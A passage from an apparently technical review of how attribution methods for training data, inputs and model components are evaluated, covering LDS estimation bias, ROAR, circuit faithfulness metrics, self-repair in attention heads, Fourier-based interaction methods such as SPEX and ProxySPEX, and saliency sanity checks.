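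Heidari and colleagues therefore also compare a surrogate's direct predictions with the outputs. In one experiment with eight groups, a nonlinear surrogate's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outputs, compared with 0.39 for the sums of its Shapley values. They also report R² on unseen subsets. An additive surrogate for a language model fine-tuned on facts reached an R² of 0.579, which implies a correlation of at least 0.76.

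### How reliable is the LDS?

Estimating an LDS takes hundreds of retraining runs, according to *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 networks on CIFAR-10 to study how accurate LDS estimates are. They found three sources of error, each of which tends to make an attribution method look worse than it is.

Some of the error comes from chance in retraining, which no predictor can anticipate and averaging over runs reduces only slowly. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.92 with averages of 20 runs.

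Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. Suppose the average of two runs has a variance of 3 across subsets, and single runs on the same subset have a variance of 4. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 2, so the choice of subset accounts for the remaining 1. A measured Pearson correlation of 0.4 then becomes 0.4 × √(3/1), or about 0.69. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs per subset left less bias than averaging 20 runs without it. The same approach can estimate the usual five-run LDS from two runs per subset, and it needs two to five times fewer retrainings overall for the same accuracy.

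The attribution method can also be noisy because its scores may depend on which trained model it analyses. Averaging scores from several models usually raises the LDS. Vary and colleagues show that researchers can often predict the LDS of a large group of models from just two of them.

The last source of error is the number of subsets. With few subsets, Spearman's correlation is too close to zero on average:

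average error = 3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

Here ρ is the true rank correlation. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of subsets that the scores put in the right order, minus the share in the wrong order. If ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33, the estimate is too low by 0.09 on average with 4 subsets, but by only 0.004 with 100. An unbiased estimate is:

corrected LDS = [(M + 1) × measured ρ − 3 × measured τ] / (M − 2)

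On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave about the same accuracy as 96 without it. Even four subsets gave an average LDS within about 3% of the value from 300. Such small numbers work only because the study averages over many test images, which cancels most of the random error in each image's result.

These biases affect comparisons between papers more than comparisons within one experiment, where every method is tested against the same retrained models. A method with an LDS of 0.4 based on single runs may predict better than one with an LDS of 0.5 based on averages of 20 runs. The corrections don't change what LDS measures, so even a precise estimate is little evidence of how well a method predicts the effects of targeted removals.

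The bias from having too few subsets also affects LDS tests of inputs, such as ContextCite's, because it comes from the rank correlation itself.

### Retraining after removing inputs

Feature attribution has its own retraining test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the method had found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained after random pixels were replaced. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random selection.

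Retraining avoids showing a network images unlike any it was trained on, because a network trained on images with grey patches can learn to ignore them.

But ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. A rent model retrained without the lift could use the height to guess whether there is a lift, and be right 90% of the time, so a small loss of accuracy would not show that the original model ignored the lift. The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the answer. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a bird, the new network may recognise the bird from that shape.

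ROAR therefore suits questions about which inputs contain information that others can't replace, not questions about which inputs a finished model uses.

### Circuit faithfulness

Many researchers who study components look for a circuit, a small set of components or connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. They usually test a circuit C by ablating everything outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two measures, which in the notation of the earlier sections are:

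faithfulness = [f(C) − f(none)] / [f(all) − f(none)]

completeness = [f(all except C) − f(none)] / [f(all) − f(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that it is enough to produce the behaviour and that nothing outside it can do the same. In the toy case, the circuit {a, c} has a faithfulness of 3/3 = 1. But ablating it leaves b, which still produces an output of 2, so the circuit's completeness is 2/3, showing a redundancy that faithfulness alone doesn't detect.

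These scores depend heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2-small for prompts like the one about Mary and John. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues changed three details:

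- Ablating the connections outside the circuit gave higher scores than ablating whole components.
- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every position in the text gave lower scores than exempting the positions specified by the circuit.

Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%. Seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed had each used a different procedure.

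The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%, because the second prompt's denominator is only 0.1. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

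*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task about coloured boxes. The fully ablated model scored almost the same as the intact one, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. Two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ by about 122 percentage points depending only on the test prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), one prompt's circuit had an error of 0.267 with 31 connections, but the error rose to about 80 as the researchers added more connections. The paper concludes that a poor score on a single prompt usually doesn't mean the circuit lacks important connections.

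Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers choose an ablation method. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built to run a known program. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Swapping in a value from another input preserves this information but zeroing destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only when the ablation is zeroing. Earlier researchers had concluded that three circuit-finding algorithms failed on this model, but the algorithms used swapping while the answer key assumed zeroing. With a matching key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

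This is a strong argument against comparing faithfulness scores from studies with different procedures. Each score is still a correct measurement for its own removal rule, so the scores aren't arbitrary.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits gives some context, but the test is easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

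### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for methods that find circuits. Each method scores a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the scores, keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. If F(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k, the two summary measures are:

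CPR = the area under F(k), from k = 0 to 1

CMD = the area between F(k) and 1, from k = 0 to 1

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means a method finds components that help with the task. A CMD (circuit-model distance) near 0 means its circuits behave like the full model, including any components that make the model worse. Testing circuits of many sizes removes the need to choose a cut-off, but in half of the range the circuits keep more than 50% of the connections, and researchers usually look for much smaller ones.

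The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. For this model, the measure is AUROC, the chance that a connection in the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows some of the results.

| How the method scores connections | CMD on names, GPT-2 | CMD on names, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
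| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Patching each connection separately gives its exact leave-one-out effect, yet it did badly in two of the three columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. They also suggest that separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections are removed at once, which is also a problem in the toy case.

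The benchmark measures CMD with counterfactual ablation, and the methods that also used it to find circuits generally did best. Mueller and colleagues expected this because those methods found circuits under conditions close to the test's. When the results were scored against a known circuit, which requires no new ablation, attribution patching did slightly better with mean or optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation. This result comes from one small model, so it doesn't establish which ablation is best, but it suggests that part of the advantage in CMD comes from using the same ablation as the test.

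Later entrants improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which it helped to combine several methods and to filter out components whose effects were unstable.

### Benchmarks for data attribution

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, so researchers need other ways to test data attribution. *LoRIF* (2026) uses the tail-patch score, which measures how much more likely an output becomes after a little further training on the highest-ranked examples. This score closely tracked LDS across most methods, with the exception of RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to that of the test example. Tail-patch is therefore a reasonable substitute for LDS when comparing methods that estimate influence, but not when comparing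 them with RepSim. Tail-patch also measures the effect of adding data to a finished model, not of removing data before training.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, test whether attribution is useful for three practical tasks.

**Selecting training data.** A model with a billion parameters averaged 49.8% accuracy on seven tests when its training data was selected at random. Selecting the data with a method that compares gradients gave 50.3% but took 11 times the computation. Selecting it with a simple classifier for educational text gave 50.6% with hardly any extra computation.

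**Finding unsafe examples.** Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With Llama-3.1-8B, RepSim scored 0.99 and LESS, a gradient-based attribution method, scored 0.63. When the harmless data included refusals of unsafe requests, their scores fell to 0.59 and 0.37. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82.

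**Tracing facts.** In earlier tests, word matching did well because the training example and the model's answer used the same words. Jiao and colleagues broke this link by replacing some names in the training data with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing gradients then found 63% of the relevant examples in its top 50, against 31% for word matching. RepSim, which they class as a baseline and not an attribution method, did as well as comparing gradients.

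No method was best at everything. The results can help someone choose a tool for one of these jobs, but they are weak evidence about counterfactual prediction, because a label such as "unsafe" describes what an example contains, not how the model would change without it. Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the examples that attribution methods had ranked highest. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made a model safer, and removing the highest-ranked facts changed its factual answers. These checks are closer to the top-k drop and are better evidence that the scores reflect real effects.

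### Which tests carry over?

Most of these tests can apply to all three kinds of element, with the changes in the table.

| Test | Where it is common | What must change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on unseen random ablations, including LDS | All three kinds | Training data require retraining, so researchers must fix the randomness or correct for it |
| R² | Surrogates fitted to ablations | Scores that give only an order need a scale and a constant |
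| Top-k drop | Inputs and components | For training data, retrain without the top examples and compare with random removals of the same size |
| ROAR | Inputs | Retraining is already the usual removal rule for data; for components, it would measure how well the rest of the network can replace a part |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Components | Keep only the top sentences or training examples, and define the output when none remain |
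| Known answers | Components and training data | Researchers must plant elements that they know determine the output, not ones that merely resemble it |
| Practical tasks | Training data | Choose tasks that suit the element, such as shortening a prompt or editing a network, and include simple alternatives |

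## What happens when effects do not add up?

An additive surrogate leaves out interactions, which are mainly of two kinds. Two elements are redundant if either alone has the same effect as both together, like a and b in the toy case. Removing both then lowers the output by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Two elements are synergistic if they have an effect only together. Removing both then lowers the output by less than that sum.

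Near-duplicate images are the usual example of redundant training data. Training examples can also be synergistic, for instance when several images together define a class boundary that no single image could define.

One word in a text can change what another means. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Without "never", the sentence becomes negative. Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is praise on its own.

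Butler and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a modified trolley problem that GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time. Additive scores pointed to individual uses of the word "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the answers. An interaction method found a joint effect of two uses of "trolley" with the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the mistake.

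Model components can be redundant or synergistic with one another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures redundancy and synergy separately for ten GPT-2 attention heads on the name task. Heads that detect a repeated word were redundant with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns (redundancy 0.226, synergy 0). Induction heads were synergistic with heads that suppress the repeated name (redundancy 0.003, synergy 0.383). Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed in combination with another head.

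### Attention heads that compensate for one another

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts often change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing two measures. An attention layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the predicted token. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

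Two changes explained the difference. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers (blocks that process each position in the text separately), which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models. They define self-repair as:

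self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

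Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalization, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. A 2% increase in a logit of 15, for example, would offset the loss of a head that contributed 0.3.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far self-repair breaks additivity on the name task in GPT-2-small. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads and three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. The logit difference between the right and wrong names is 2.57 in the intact model, and the table gives the drop from that value.

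| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group seems unimportant as long as the other works. Gong and colleagues prove that scores measured one element at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. In the toy case, b's leave-one-out effect and gradient are both 0, as they would be for an element that never matters.

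Their method, CoAx, therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads, and ranks heads by the increase. In the toy case, removing a raises the effect of b from 0 to 2, while the effect of c stays at 1. On the name task, CoAx ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between CoAx's scores and directly measured repair across twelve tests on four mechanisms.

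### Do backups switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it, and that the ablation ends this opposition. The words "repair" and "backup" suggest instead that a component starts to act when another fails. Suppose one component adds 3 to the output, and a second reads the first and subtracts two-thirds of its value, so the output is 1. Ablating the first component lowers the output to 0, because the second then has nothing to subtract. The first component has a direct effect of 3 but a total effect of 1, even though no component started to act after the ablation.

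Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much other neurons and directions inside the model contributed at each step. A backup that switches on would show no response until the signal was weak enough. A component that always opposes the signal would follow a straight line:

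contribution = own part + γλ

Of 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that those directions opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the contributions at two other steps, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

Gong and colleagues describe their backups as dormant, but one of their experiments fits the straight line better. As they reduced the primary heads' output in steps of a quarter, the average drop from ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found opposition without ablation, with each layer in five of seven model families tending to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so this pattern cannot explain its self-repair.

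*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the compensation in GPT-2 XL into separate sources. After ten heads that retrieve information were ablated, the other components restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by a known group of opposing heads and 0.51 from changes in all the remaining heads and MLP layers. The 0.51 may also include opposition that ended, so it does not show that any component switched on. In either case, summing the effects of separate ablations gives the wrong prediction for a joint ablation.

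### The Fourier expansion

The Fourier expansion divides an output function into separate effects and interactions. Let xᵢ be 1 if element i is kept and −1 if it is removed. Any function of the subset S can then be written as:

f(S) = the sum of F(T) × (the product of xᵢ over every i in T), over all sets T

Each F(T) is a coefficient. It is the average output when T is empty, the separate effect of an element when T contains only that element, and an interaction between elements when T is larger. To calculate F(T), we multiply the output for each subset by the matching product of 1s and −1s, then average over all subsets.

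For the pair a and b in the toy case, the product is 1 when both are kept or both removed, and −1 otherwise. Taking the rows of the toy table in order, the average is (0 + 1 − 2 − 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 + 3) / 8 = −0.5. The full expansion is:

f = 2 + 0.5xₐ + 0.5x_b + 0.5x_c − 0.5xₐx_b

Removing an element changes its x by 2, so a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to the additive score of 1 found earlier. If all subsets are equally likely, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Here it is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The three single elements account for 0.75, which is the surrogate's R². The pair accounts for the remaining 0.25, which the additive surrogate missed.

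The table applies the same calculation to three functions of just two elements.

| Pattern | Output with both, one or neither | Separate drops | Joint drop | Pair coefficient | Best additive R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 2, 2, 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Both are needed | 2, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Each reverses the other | 2, 0, 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is an idealised version of "never fails". All of the variance comes from the pair, so the best an additive surrogate can do is predict the average output every time.

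### Harmonic analysis of datamodels

The study of such expansions is called harmonic analysis. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used it to ask why an additive function can predict the result of training a deep network. They adjusted the expansion to work for any probability p of keeping an example. They proved that the best additive scores are then rescaled coefficients of single examples, and that the remaining error is the sum of the squared coefficients of all larger sets.

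Their explanation for why this error is often small rests on noise stability. Take a random training set, then make a second one by copying each example's status (kept or removed) with probability ρ and drawing it afresh otherwise. If networks trained on the two sets tend to give similar outputs, f has high noise stability. Saunshi and colleagues expect this for large datasets, since swapping some random examples for others should not change a network much. The average product of the two outputs is:

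h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

Here Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients for sets of k elements. High stability limits the error, because interactions among many examples contribute very little to h when ρ is small.

The formula can also be used to measure the error without fitting a surrogate. In the toy case, h is 4 at ρ = 0, 4.4375 at ρ = 0.5 and 5 at ρ = 1. Only B₀, B₁ and B₂ are nonzero, so these three values give B₀ = 4, B₁ = 0.75 and B₂ = 0.25. For real networks, the three values give an estimate, and the number of training runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

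Saunshi and colleagues applied this to 1,000 test examples, and for almost half of them the estimated error was below 10% of the average squared output. The average squared output includes the constant B₀, so the error looks smaller than it would as a share of the variance. In the toy case, the error is 5% of the average squared output but 25% of the variance. The researchers also found that additive fits were best for examples that networks classified very confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. Part of that pattern may arise because a confident margin makes B₀ large, which lowers the error as a share of the average squared output.

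Saunshi and colleagues also studied the removal of groups of training examples. The error from adding up the examples' separate effects can grow exponentially with the size of the group, for instance when a network succeeds only if it has seen more than half of a set of related images. Choosing a different output function can remove the problem. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are the number of related images kept, out of ten, minus 5. Removing one image from the full set lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982. Removing all ten lowers it to 0.007, a drop nearly nine times as large as the sum of the ten individual drops. On the log-odds scale, each image contributes exactly 1, so the effects add up. Datamodels predict a margin, which behaves much like the log-odds, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason datamodel scores add up so well.

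### SPEX

A surrogate can include interactions, but there are too many to try them all. A prompt of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. Earlier interaction methods handled about 20 inputs at most. SPEX handles around 1,000 by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and that these involve few elements, usually fewer than five. It finds them in four steps:

1. Run the model on carefully chosen groups of masks, where a mask is a list of which inputs to hide. The Fourier transform of each group's outputs gives sums of coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
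2. Repeat each group with certain elements flipped, so that kept elements are removed and removed ones are kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of flipped elements.
3. Identify the set from the pattern of signs. In the toy case, flipping a or b reverses the sign of the pair's coefficient, but flipping c does not, so the set must be a and b.
4. Use the coefficients found so far to separate the remaining sums, and repeat.

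Flipping elements one at a time would take one repeat per element. SPEX chooses its flips using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal, so the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the number of elements. On long inputs, Kang and colleagues reconstructed model outputs up to 20% better than with additive methods. But SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs, which is too many for a large model.

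### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls by using a further regularity. When a large set of inputs has a strong interaction, its smaller subsets usually do too. They checked 20 examples from each of two tasks. For a typical strong interaction, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one element were also among the strongest. Decision trees, which predict an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX uses them as follows:

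1. Draw random masks, replace the hidden inputs with a placeholder and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the records. This method builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
5. Re-estimate the kept coefficients by regression on the original records, if this improves predictions on records left out of the fit.

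The third step works from the ends of each tree back to its first question. In the toy case, one tree could ask whether a is present. If it is, the tree predicts 2. If not, it asks about b and predicts 2 or 0, which is 1 + x_b. To combine the two branches, we take their average and add xₐ times half their difference:

(2 + 1 + x_b)/2 + xₐ(2 − 1 − x_b)/2 = 1.5 + 0.5xₐ + 0.5x_b − 0.5xₐx_b

A second tree for c adds 0.5 + 0.5x_c, which completes the expansion above.

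Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two sets of questions about texts, and images with captions. Its R² on new masks was about 20% higher than that of LASSO, the usual additive fit, and ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This is good evidence that LASSO's remaining error came from interactions rather than from too few masks.

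Finding interactions takes many more ablations than ContextCite uses. For 100 inputs, the smallest test used about 1,300 masks and the largest about 5,300, compared with 32 to 256 for ContextCite. The experiments do not show whether interactions are worth fitting with so few masks. ProxySPEX also does worse when a strong interaction has no strong subsets, as in the idealised "never fails". Neither word has an average effect in that example, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's predictions.

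### From inputs to training images and attention heads

Butler and colleagues then applied the same algorithm to training data. They used the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, and looked for interactions among the 50,000 training images in their effects on the networks' results for 60 test images. Redundant groups often contained images that looked alike, while synergistic groups could mix classes. The synergistic group for one test photo of a car included a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe.

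These results are illustrations, because Butler and colleagues did not report how well the surrogate predicted networks left out of the fit, and did not retrain without the groups they found. Such tests matter because 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs, some of which may appear to interact by chance. The study also used only six ablations per training image, compared with about 13 per input in the smallest test on 100 inputs. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for finding synergy is imperfect, since one group it labeled synergistic consisted of redundant bird images.

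The second application concerned attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers took 96 heads from three neighbouring layers at a time and zeroed random subsets, scaling up the remaining heads' output to compensate. For each of 5,000 subsets, they recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to keep, then measured accuracy on the other 111 questions, which had not been used to fit the surrogate.

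The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices, at every number of heads and in all three groups of layers. Some pruned models did better than the full model. Interactions mattered little in the first layers and more in the last, mostly between heads in the same layer.

This shows that the interactions were useful for choosing heads, at least on one subject. But the test is so small that one question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, and it does not measure how accurately the surrogate predicts new ablations. Accuracy also depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so some of the interactions might disappear if the surrogate predicted margins instead.

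### Why additive surrogates still predict well

The main reason is that random ablations seldom remove interacting elements together. In the toy case, lowering each element's chance of removal from 50% to 5% reduces the additive surrogate's mean squared error from 0.25 to about 0.009, because a and b are then hardly ever missing together. Gong and colleagues' results show the same thing in a real network. Effects were roughly additive for random sets of eleven heads but far from additive for their eleven primary and backup heads. A random 5% of GPT-2-small's 144 heads is only seven heads, too few to include all eleven.

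With many elements, even a small ablation removes many pairs of elements. COAR zeroes 5% of 22,720 filters at a time, which removes about 645,000 pairs. However, a fitted score already includes the element's average interaction with whatever else is missing. Only the variation around that average remains as error, and this error is small if most interactions are weak.

Datamodels remove half of the training data, so small ablations cannot explain their success. Noise stability and the use of margins are more likely explanations. It is still unclear how well the effects of components add up. COAR's scores leave more than half of the variation in the output unexplained, and some of that may come from having too few ablations rather than from effects that do not add up. Saunshi and colleagues' estimator for training data could help to separate these two causes, since it needs only the outputs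 of pairs of related ablations.

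## Which other failures do the three kinds of attribution share?

Some problems clearly affect more than one kind of attribution. Ablation can push a model into states that did not occur in training, redundant elements can hide each other's effects, and tests on random subsets can miss the removals that matter. Researchers have documented several other failures mainly for one kind of element. Such a failure affects the other kinds only if they share its cause, so we need to check each failure separately.

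### Scores that ignore what the model learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether feature attributions depend on the trained model at all. A saliency map shows each pixel's attribution score as an image. In one test, they replaced a network's weights with random values, one block of layers at a time from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

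Maps made from plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same map for a fully random network as for the trained one. The two networks respond differently when pixels are removed, so the same scores must be wrong for at least one of them, which rules out guided backpropagation as a way to predict ablations.

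Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised, and their ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods multiply the gradient by the input, which dominates the product.

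An attribution map that looks similar after the model's weights are randomized can still be correct. Suppose a linear model applies the weights 2, −1 and 1 to three pixels with values 0, 0 and 5, and removing a pixel means setting it to 0. Gradient × input gives scores of 0, 0 and 5. With random weights of −3, 4 and −2, the scores are 0, 0 and −10. Both maps highlight only the third pixel, because the other two are already 0 and removing them changes nothing. Each map exactly predicts the effect of every ablation on its own model.

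Later studies narrowed the original finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested responded to random weights if the method left the gradients unmodified during the backward pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images, so the test result depends on the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

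Scores from ablating components can't be insensitive in this way, because each one comes from running the actual network. But they carry a related risk of false discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper cites work in which circuit discovery and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An ablation score can correctly predict that a component of a random network has a large effect on the output, but that doesn't mean the component performs a learned task.

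The paper recommends applying the same method to randomised copies of the network and checking whether the trained network's result stands out. With twenty copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. The paper demonstrates this test on probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, so the evidence that it would work for component attribution is indirect.

The nearest equivalent for training data is a result from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They found that attribution scores calculated on models that had never been trained on the dataset were still informative on a range of tasks. They present this as a way to save computation, but for a saliency map it would be a warning sign.

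The difference comes from what the scores predict. A saliency map describes one trained model, so it should depend on that model's weights. Most data attribution methods predict the average result of retraining, which doesn't depend on any particular set of final weights. An untrained network may already respond similarly to similar examples, and that could be enough to rank them roughly. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also found that scores from a substitute model worked well if the substitute belonged to the same family of architectures as the target, and poorly otherwise. This suggests that the architecture supplies part of the information.

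In the single-model setting, an attribution method that is insensitive to the weights would be failing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out that LDS can't evaluate attribution for a specific checkpoint. This is true of the usual version, which retrains with new random seeds, but the version used to test MAGIC fixes the seed and so could detect the insensitivity.

### Instability across seeds, prompts and settings

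Attribution scores can vary because of randomness in training or in which ablations or prompts are chosen. A gradient gives the same scores every time for a finished model and a fixed prompt.

The best-known warning about attribution to training data concerns settings more than random seeds. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence functions with actual retraining, starting from the already trained parameters, on a small dataset of flower measurements. On the most influential sixth of the training examples, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Basu and colleagues point to the linear estimate, whose error grew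 with the curvature of the loss. Approximating the Hessian was not the main cause, because the networks were small enough to compute it exactly.

Later work shows that this pessimism was partly unwarranted. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions from the distribution of outcomes over training runs, without assuming a convex loss. MAGIC predicts the effects of removing a small amount of training data almost perfectly, which shows that an exact derivative can work well for deep networks. But Ilyas and Engstrom say that if training is not smooth, no method that adds up scores can predict its results well, so the warning still holds for many standard training procedures.

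*f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores vary between seeds, even when only the order of the data differs. Removing the examples that were influential in one run may therefore not have the expected effect on a newly trained model. The paper proposes treating influence as a statistical test of whether the distribution of results with an example differs from the distribution without it.

Circuits are unstable in a different way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits with ten connections each that share seven have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54.

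Two other studies used the same measure. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for circuits behind toxic text and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Certified Circuits* (2026) tested a method designed to find stable circuits in image networks.

| What changed between searches | Models | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | GPT-2-small and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.56 |
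| New prompts of the same type | GPT-2-small and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | GPT-2-small and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 |
| New examples of toxic text | Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 |
| New examples of sycophancy | Gemma-2-2B | 0.58 |
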